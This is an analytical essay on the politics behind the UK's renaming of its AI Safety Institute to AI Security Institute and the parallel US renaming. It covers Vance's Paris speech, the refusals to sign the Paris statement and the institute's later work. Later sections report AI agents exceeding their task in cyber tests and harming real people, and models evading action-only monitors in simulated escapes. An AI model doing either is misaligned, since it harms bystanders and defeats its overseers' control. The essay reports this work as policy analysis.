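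Vance himself warned of a danger in one part of the speech, the passage on hostile states. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block their routes to capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Misuse of this kind had been half of the agenda at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Vance therefore accepted part of what that summit had called safety, though he discussed it as national security and never called it "safety".

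Vance left out the other half, loss of control. Near the end of the speech he described holding the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which are "dangerous in the wrong hands" and serve liberty in the right ones. People who worry about loss of control fear that an AI system might act against the person using it, which a sabre cannot do.

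Vance used the word "safety" five times. He used it once to name the Bletchley summit and twice when discussing regulations that incumbents ask for. He also said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and near the end he conceded that his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not define the word or mention the institutes.

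Vance also did not mention effective altruism, any of its members or funders, or a stand-in such as "doomers". This is evidence against the idea that stigma drove the administration's attitude, and stronger evidence than silence in a press release, since Vance had a quarter of an hour and was in a combative mood. But he attacked few opponents by name. He did not name China, although he clearly meant it when he spoke of regimes that export subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and he did not say which companies were asking for regulation. He might therefore have left out the movement even if he had it in mind.

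### The argument about incumbents

Vance came closest to attacking the safety movement in a passage that lasted little more than half a minute. He asked who was demanding regulation "most aggressively" and answered that it was very often people who already had an advantage in the market. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether those rules would help the public or the company.

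Economists call this problem regulatory capture. Complying with a rule costs a large company a small part of its revenue and may cost a start-up more than it has. A leading company can therefore gain from a rule that binds it too, because the rule keeps competitors out. If so, such a company's request for regulation is poor evidence that the public needs it.

Vance had made the same argument seven months earlier, when he was a senator from Ohio and had not yet joined Trump's ticket. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 11 July 2024, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that the chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to talk about "the terrible safety dangers" of AI and ask for quick regulation. He feared that laws passed under that pressure would favour those companies over consumers. Morgan Reed, the witness he was questioning, spoke for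 software developers and agreed. Reed told another senator that government licensing of AI models would favour the firms with the most lawyers and leave the market with "three, four, maybe five competitors". Other Republicans on the committee shared Vance's view. Eric Schmitt of Missouri went further and described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies.

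The argument resembles critics' charge against effective altruists that people who warn of catastrophe serve the interests of the big AI companies. But that charge also requires showing that researchers, campaigners and donors outside the companies are working for them, knowingly or not, and Vance did not try to show this. In both the hearing and the speech, he suspected the companies themselves. He mentioned nonprofit organisations only in the passage on bias, where his examples were about race and sex. A listener who already thought effective altruists were a front for Anthropic or OpenAI could have heard the passage as a reference to them, but his wording does not require that reading. The French government's AI commission had made nearly the same complaint in March 2024.

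Vance's argument is a sound reason to distrust a lobbyist, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A rule can protect both the public and an incumbent, as licensing does in medicine, and Vance said only that politicians "ought to ask" whom a rule benefits. The argument applies poorly to the safety institutes, which could not make rules and tested models by agreement with the companies. It also fits awkwardly with Vance's defense, a few minutes earlier, of America's "most productive tech companies" against the Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties fall on the largest platforms.

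### The subject or the politics around it

Vance's other remarks suggest that he disliked the politics of AI safety more than the subject. At the 2024 hearing he began by saying, "I fully admit that there are a number of issues I worry about", and gave the example that more believable chatbots would help predators reach children online, which he called a real and bipartisan concern. He objected that a "legitimate concern" was being used to justify "preemptive overregulation". Axios (2024) reported the same day that he was sceptical of AI regulation because it would entrench big technology companies, but left out his worries about AI. In Paris he again accepted the need to protect children from predators online, just before he attacked the policing of misinformation.

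Vance spoke about the risks of AI at greater length three months after Paris, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. They spoke in Rome in May 2025, the day after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Vance was relaxed about jobs. He pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and he expected AI to give lorry drivers safer work and better pay. He worried more about "pretty much everything non-economic". He thought AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" for teenagers who came to prefer chatbots to people, since chatbots, unlike friends or spouses, have no needs of their own. He could also imagine a world, "very soon", with no cybersecurity, where bank accounts were unsafe and AI disrupted communications in space.

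Douthat had introduced the subject by mentioning his previous guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been making "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper, and he did not mock it or the people behind it. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He would not have needed this argument about rivalry if he thought loss of control was nonsense.

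Vance also told Douthat that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was. A year later, Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical to AI and urged restraint that would not stop progress. Vance told NBC News that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", though he had only looked at parts and summaries, according to *Vance calls Pope Leo's AI warnings 'profound'*, a copy of the story posted by the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026).

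These interviews are limited evidence of Vance's views. He is a Catholic and was talking about a pope, in one case to a fellow Catholic, and praising an encyclical does not commit him to any policy. He raised worries about children, loneliness and cyberattacks himself, but discussed loss of control only after Douthat brought it up. Still, his remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought the whole subject was discredited by the people who promoted it. In May 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Department renamed its institute, he publicly expressed worry about the kind of cyber risk the institute had been testing for.

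### Why the United States did not sign

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* notes that it did not immediately explain its refusal, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, wrote that it had declined to give its reasons. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. He then left without hearing Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke next.

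The reasons are known only from unnamed sources. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British broadcaster LBC carried reports that they objected to words such as "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable".

The drafters left existential risk out of the statement and the Americans still did not sign, so it cannot explain their refusal, although the *Times* of London had listed it among their objections. The statement's title included the words "inclusive and sustainable". Trump had campaigned against climate policy and diversity programmes and had begun to dismantle both in his first days back in office, so his government had ample reason to reject the statement whatever it thought about safety. China's signature may have made refusing easier for a delegation that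 was warning others against authoritarian partners, but none of these reports gives it as a reason.

The American refusal is therefore weak evidence about the word "safety". It is consistent with a new government applying its general programme to AI, and it would probably have happened even if the drafters had never used the word.

### Why Britain did not sign

The British government did give reasons for not signing. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on 11 February that the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". He said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". He insisted that Britain had always wanted safety "baked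 into AI from the outset" and spoke of continuing to support "our AI Safety Institute", which was renamed three days later.

Ministers kept to this wording for months. On 26 February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, was asked in the House of Lords whether Britain would propose amendments. He replied that the government had "agreed with much" of the text and repeated the two complaints almost word for word, but did not say whether Britain had amendments to suggest (*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records). On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked him which words the government had wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", then praised the renamed institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI* (2025)). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross, answered a similar question with the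 same two sentences in a letter to Lord Effingham (Twycross (2025)).

None of these answers identifies a passage that Britain wanted to change. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, was no more specific on the day, telling Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) of the regulatory news service MLex that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body for AI and society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

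This vagueness added to the suspicion that Britain was following Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey reported such speculation on the day of the refusal. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, attributed the decision partly to "strategic alignment with the US" in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, later described the refusal as part of a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities.

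Starmer's government had a motive to side with Washington. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would hit Britain, and the BBC understood that London would not immediately retaliate because it wanted to stay on good terms with the United States. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance "to work closely with our US partners".

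Downing Street denied that Britain's refusal was connected to the American one. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. "This is about our own national interest." On the same day, Starmer's office also said that discussions were still going on, according to Reuters. The government either decided late or was not ready to announce its decision, and in both cases it could see what the Americans were doing before it committed itself.

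The complaint was at least accurate, because the Paris statement has little about security. But the Seoul Declaration used the word just as sparingly, and Britain co-hosted that summit and signed. Britain had a Conservative government then, and it signed alongside other documents that dealt with severe risks. The two cases are still similar enough to suggest that a thin treatment of security did not, by itself, always prevent Britain from signing.

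Twycross pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which is also evidence that it did not share the American objections. If Britain had only wanted to copy Washington, it would have had good reason to stay out of the sustainability agreement.

The British complaint was nearly the opposite of Vance's. Vance said that governments worried too much about the dangers of AI, while the British government said that the statement dealt with one of those dangers too lightly. CSIS wrote that the two countries had refused "for very different reasons", and the Law Gazette called the reasons "contrary". Britain's stated position was closer to that of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group led by Max Tegmark, which according to CSIS had urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and lacked ambition. The British complaint overlapped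 with Vance's speech only in the minute and a half he spent on hostile states. The spokesman's other word, "opportunity", was also the theme of Vance's speech, but Labour had already published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January, so the spokesman need not have taken the word from Vance.

Probably both explanations are partly right. British officials may have found the text weak on security but been willing to sign it anyway, as governments often are with non-binding declarations, until the American refusal made signing diplomatically riskier and refusing less isolating. Only the record of the negotiations could show whether Britain would have signed if the United States had. The stated reason was not improvised, though. Three days later Kyle put the same word, "security", into the name of the British institute, and a government does not usually prepare a new name and remit for a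 public body in three days.

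## Britain renames its institute from Safety to Security

### What Kyle announced

On 13 February 2025, two days after Vance spoke in Paris, Axios (2025) cited unnamed sources who said Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. Kyle sent Axios a statement calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", and Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) carries the same line. Neither the government's press release announcing the new name on 14 February nor Kyle's speech contains it. The omission may be an accident of drafting, but Kyle sounded more like Vance in these two American outlets than he did to British readers.

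Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political leaders and defence officials. The UK government said in its press release that a new criminal misuse team at the institute would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier models.

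Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, yet the press release said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both can be true only if the staff had never concentrated on bias, and the government was inconsistent about whether they had. The press release used the future tense, which suggested that something was about to stop. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the institute's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and that "They are not politicians – nor should they be." By 24 February, he referred to the past as well. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

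The press release also leaves out loss of control, one of the institute's four original areas of testing. Some journalists concluded that the institute had dropped the subject. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a report for Fortune, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* describes an institute that would now devote itself to AI cyber threats.

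Kyle's speech contradicts them. He listed research into how AI "could undermine human control" alongside the work on weapons and cyberattacks. He cited Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report on dangers from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. He said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, "would be catastrophic" and had to be "avoided at all costs". Sunak had spoken more calmly about the same possibility in 2023, when he told the public not to lose sleep over it.

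The documents of 24 February fall somewhere in between. Kyle (2025) wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. He repeated Bengio's warning and said that the country could not ignore such risks, but he no longer used the word "catastrophic". Kyle seems to have wanted research on loss of control to continue without drawing much attention to it, since he raised the subject in front of the world's defence officials but left it out of the press release.

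### The critics and the institute's record

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Such a backlash would hinder the government, which wanted people to adopt the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In remarks published by UKAuthority, Birtwistle also connected the change with the government's refusal to sign in Paris.

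Meyer asked the government who would watch for bias if the institute did not, and had received no answer when his article appeared. Kyle told Onwurah in his letter that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. This only partly replaces what the institute could do, because the institute had access to the most capable models, sometimes before release, and the Challenge does not test those models for bias.

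Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, worried instead about the use of frontier AI in defence. She thought the partnership with the defence laboratory meant that the British government was turning to it. She pointed out that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The press release that announced the institute's new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Another part of the government, the Sovereign AI unit, had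 arranged that partnership, but Khlaaf's point about independence still applies.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had already answered such criticism in the press release, saying, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." Some critics agreed with him and therefore thought the renaming pointless. A research centre at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, said the rebranding "achieves little" because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats (ITIF, 2025).

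The critics were right that the institute's remit had been broader. Ministers had included bias and discrimination in their list of tests in 2023, and Sunak had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. According to Meyer, the institute had also invited grant applications on the ways AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. The change therefore did remove some work from the remit, but Hogarth was right about the emphasis, since that work was never most of what the institute did.

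If so, the exclusion freed few staff and little money, and mainly changed how the institute looked. The mention of "freedom of speech" is telling, because nobody had given the institute a mandate over speech. The closest task in its founding paper was testing whether models could help an attacker spread disinformation on a large scale. Kyle was denying a charge that the institute's own documents gave no reason to make. In February 2025, the people making that charge against AI governance most loudly were in Washington.

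### Labour's programme

The government presented the renaming as part of its plans for growth. The phrase "Plan for Change", Starmer's name for his list of targets, appears six times in the press release, including the title. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" in an approach that would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". The government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan a few weeks earlier.

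In Munich he argued that businesses adopt a technology only if they trust it, so a government that wants growth from AI must first deal with the risks. He cited the institute's findings that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had found a way round the safeguards of every model they examined. He also assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

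This explains why a government devoted to growth would keep the institute and add to its work, but not why it changed the name, since an institute for "safety" would reassure a nervous buyer at least as well as one for "security". Kyle said in Munich that the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", and he appealed to "public expectations" again in the letter. He cited no survey in either place.

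Labour had also inherited the institute from Sunak, and new governments often remake such bodies as their own. But Kyle kept the institute's chair, and the new name, "AI Security Institute", kept the initials AISI. Keeping the initials made the change easier and may be part of the reason officials chose "security". The January action plan would also have been a natural occasion to rename the institute, but the government didn't do so then.

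### Washington, Munich and the delayed AI bill

Much of the press interpreted the renaming as a response to the Trump administration. Meyer saw a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and Bloomberg Law presented it as an effort to align with the United States. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* cites Politico reporters who noticed wording changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech.

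Vance's speech cannot have caused the whole package, though. He spoke on a Tuesday and the news leaked that Thursday, which left Kyle's department too little time to agree a joint team with the Home Office, a partnership with the defence laboratory and a deal with an American company. Starmer's spokesman had also used the two themes of Kyle's announcement, "opportunity and security", on the day of Vance's speech. No published document from before Paris contains the new name, so the case for earlier planning rests on inference. However, an official could have added the sentence excluding bias and free speech after Vance spoke, since that would have taken only a few minutes.

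Earlier planning would not rule out American influence either. British officials had known since November 2024 that Trump would return to office, and since January that he had revoked Biden's order on AI. They could also see, as Axios pointed out, that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had a bipartisan bill to set up an American centre without "safety" in its name. A department preparing for the new administration could have decided weeks before Paris that the word "safety" was a liability.

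Choosing Munich gave Kyle an audience of allies for a promise to protect their citizens too, and it suited an institute that was moving closer to the defence ministry. On the day Kyle said that his scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech", Vance spoke at the same conference and accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech. Kyle's officials had written the press release before Vance spoke, but the American complaint was an old one and they had good reason to expect it.

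The most direct reports that ministers were worried about Washington concern Labour's delay of a planned AI bill, rather than the renaming. The bill would have required companies to submit large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to the institute for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill was expected soon after the July 2024 election, but that fear of a backlash from the new American administration repeatedly delayed it. In City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, three Labour sources put the new date at summer 2025 at the earliest, and ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, especially by American technology firms. In TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, Onwurah asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticisms by Vance and Elon Musk. Comment in Queen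 Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* lists the delay among several moves that Britain hoped would help it avoid American tariffs.

Kyle later dropped the narrow bill in favour of a broader one. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reports that the broader bill would also cover copyright, after protests from artists, and would probably come after May 2026. The later delay therefore also had a domestic cause.

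The bill mattered far more than the name, because it would have made compulsory the tests that companies still accept voluntarily. If Labour's anonymous sources were right, ministers delayed the bill to avoid annoying Washington, and a government willing to do that would not have hesitated to change a name for the same reason. But this is an inference from how the government handled the bill. None of the sources connects the name itself with an American request, or with a meeting at which British ministers discussed what the Americans would like.

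"Lockstep" is also a poor description of the speech. Three days after Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", Kyle told an international audience that losing control of advanced AI would be a catastrophe. He praised American companies for leading on security risks, then said that Britain would scrutinise all models, wherever they came from. American influence probably explains the sentence about free speech and some of the tone, but it explains very little of the programme of work.

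China was also a motive, although Kyle did not name it. Early in the speech he cited DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen, and later he said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The AI Security Institute has since tested the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Rivalry with China is one reason to measure that gap, and caution is another, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copies of it.

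### The case for effective altruism

Kyle came closest to mentioning effective altruism near the start of the Munich speech. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said, before turning to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. A minister who wanted to distance himself from effective altruists without naming them would likely use a word like "doomsayers."

The rest of the speech makes that reading difficult. Kyle was talking about economic promise at that point, and he contrasted the pessimists with people who are hopeful about change. Although he rejected their pessimism, he later warned of losing control of AGI, which is the main worry of people generally called AI doomsayers.

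British ministers had reason to know about the movement's reputation. In September 2023 Politico reported on how Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping Sunak's AI plans, and effective altruism featured heavily in the article. If that coverage had influenced Kyle's department seventeen months later, the people it concerned should have been at risk of losing their positions. But Hogarth, who had warned in the Financial Times in April 2023 against a race to "God-like AI", stayed on as chair, and the government quoted him in the press release.

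It also quoted Dario Amodei. The agreement with Anthropic was the first result of a plan to work with leading AI companies on public services and scientific research. Meyer reports that it was not exclusive and that nobody disclosed financial terms. The government also intended to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to study how AI is changing work. Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, so ministers worried about a link with the movement would probably not have announced this partnership on the day they renamed the institute. They may not have known about those ties or may not have cared, but in either case stigma was not driving the decision to rename it.

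The institute's staff behaved no differently after the renaming. In May 2026 two of its teams published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit. They posted it with a job advertisement on LessWrong, an online forum that shares many of its writers and readers with effective altruism. Recruiting there suggests that the institute was not trying to distance itself from the movement.

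The remaining possibility is that the institute's supporters wanted a politically safer name. Hogarth welcomed the change, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was unconcerned, saying that the title could change but "the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Both men were reacting to a decision already made, and nothing published shows that anyone at the institute proposed the name. The renaming did protect the institute's work, because a "security" body was easier to defend to a sceptical American visitor or a Treasury official, but that benefit may not have been intended.

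### The institute's work since the renaming

Ten months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of testing. By then it had studied more than thirty frontier systems. In the report, it described itself as a government organisation "dedicated to AI safety and security research". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers subjects including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence.

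| Area in 2023 | Kyle's announcement, February 2025 | Work since then |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Kept, with the defence laboratory as a partner | Cyber tests of open and closed models |
| Societal impacts | Bias and discrimination excluded | Studies of persuasion and of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI |
| Safeguards | Kept | Testing and research on stronger safeguards |
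| Loss of control | Absent from the press release, prominent in the speech | Research on alignment, control and monitoring |

Only the second row shows a clear loss, and part of that work survived. The institute published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 it announced that its human influence researchers had released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. Both projects study the effects of AI on society without requiring a civil servant to decide what counts as bias, the part of the work that Kyle had disowned.

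In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers. The fund is hard to explain if ministers had adopted the word "security" to get away from speculative risks. Alignment matters most to people who fear that a system may one day act against its operators, and it has little to do with fraud or terrorism.

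In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, which had started with £100 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

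The companies kept cooperating with the institute. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. They credit the institute with helping to give Britain some of the world's deepest AI expertise, and argue that privileged access to models serves both national security and growth. This is close to what Kyle had promised in Munich. But the access still depends on Anthropic's consent, which the bill that ministers delayed would have made unnecessary.

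In August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) went beyond their task in a small number of the institute's cyber tests and took sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October staff had tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, and could resume most of the work. The tests were meant to assess whether criminals could misuse a model, but they also produced a small case of models acting in ways their operators did not intend. "Security" is difficult to separate from the older meaning of "safety" when one experiment can involve both.

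The institute's staff drew a similar lesson in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, studied whether people can still catch an AI agent when it does something wrong. A common method is to have a second model read the agent's actions, or the reasoning it writes before acting, and block harmful steps. This works only if the actions or reasoning reveal what the agent is doing wrong. The researchers had tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in their tests of unreleased models since May, and found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

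The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises findings that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the testers had asked for the escape, this is evidence of ability, not intent. The paper states that "Alignment is not solved" and calls oversight an increasingly critical part of "AI safety". The institute published this work twenty-two months after Kyle removed "Safety" from its name, on the risk that had seemed furthest from the new name.

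### Burnham and the return of the word

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI. Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham was willing to disagree publicly with an American president, whatever Starmer's ministers had been willing to do in February 2025 to stay close to Washington.

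The institute got the job of working out what such standards might contain. It set out its plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which said that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, and offered to help them agree on good practice that could later become formal standards.

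On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They said they "remain highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

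He told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed that governments agree on four protections:

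- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent tests, which remain voluntary. He promised to pass a cyber security bill but announced no bill to regulate AI.

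Burnham's office used the word "safety" three times in its announcement. He wanted "AI safety" at the top of the G20 agenda and a compact "on AI safety", and he wanted other countries to use the institute to help ensure "the safety of frontier AI models". "Security" appears only in the institute's name and in references to cyber security. In October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that Britain should lead the world in "AI safety and security".

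Burnham's vocabulary is limited evidence about Kyle's motives, because a different prime minister was speaking after nearly two years of rapid progress in AI and a year of accidents. The institute's usage is better evidence, since it was already describing its work as "safety and security research" in December 2025, while Starmer was in office. The government's aversion to the word "safety" had therefore never gone much further than the institute's name. Burnham also kept some of Kyle's caution about tone, telling the committee that the picture was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist. He did not propose to restore the institute's old name.

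## How the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

### A new name before the election

Eight weeks before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, members of Congress from both parties proposed taking "safety" out of the American institute's name. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced their bill in the House on 9 September 2024. His cosponsors were Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and two California Democrats, Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren. U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability and given it a basis in law for six years.

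The sponsors dropped "safety" from the centre's name but kept it as part of the centre's work. They used the word more than a dozen times in the text, usually at the end of a list, as in "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The centre was to measure what AI systems can do, help write voluntary standards, and support research on risks "across several timescales", which could include distant dangers as well as present ones. To rule out regulation, the sponsors gave the centre no new enforcement powers, let companies decide whether to share data, and barred federal, state and local agencies from using what a company had shared to regulate it.

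When the committee took up the bill on 11 September, its chairman, Frank Lucas, gave reasons for the centre but did not explain its name. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, he expected the centre to help set standards that would make global AI development reflect American values. He stressed that the nine AI bills before the committee "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements".

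Lofgren was "disappointed" by the name, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. She thought the change might seem cosmetic, since the institute's mission would stay the same, but that it "could create new confusion domestically and internationally". A cosponsor who complains about part of her own bill has usually conceded it to somebody, so Republicans probably asked for the change. Committee staff hinted at a similar division when they told FedScoop how the bill differed from a Senate version. The Republicans' spokesperson called the House bill more "stripped down", while Democratic staff said the biggest differences were in the mission's focus on AI safety and misuse.

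The committee also argued about the bill's funding. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, thought the $10 million it authorised for the 2025 fiscal year was too little compared with what Britain and Canada were spending. Lucas replied that it was double what NIST had spent on all its AI work in the 2024 fiscal year. The members then approved the bill by voice vote. The law firm DLA Piper's account of the session, *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), describes this bill as the only one to cause dissension.

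Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). So did Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group whose *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) "strongly endorses" it. Despite its early ties to effective altruism, Anthropic was evidently not attached to the word "safety". These organisations would have been among the first to object if they had thought that a new name meant the end of the testing.

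If the institute's supporters had wanted a politically safer name, one would expect them to propose it in advance and keep the institute's work intact, as the bill did. But none of them is on record as giving that reason, and the bill could equally have been a compromise in which Democrats got a permanent institute and Republicans got the word "safety" removed. The move to rename the institute had begun by September 2024, before Trump won the election, DeepSeek released the model that alarmed investors or Vance spoke in Paris, so none of these events can have started it.

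### What Republicans held against the institute

Some Republicans accepted the word "safety" in 2024. Three Republican senators, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute under its existing name. The Senate Commerce Committee passed the bill on 31 July, as IT Brew (2024) reported, over the objections of its senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Cruz complained that the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" in the hands of White House political officials and people from big technology companies.

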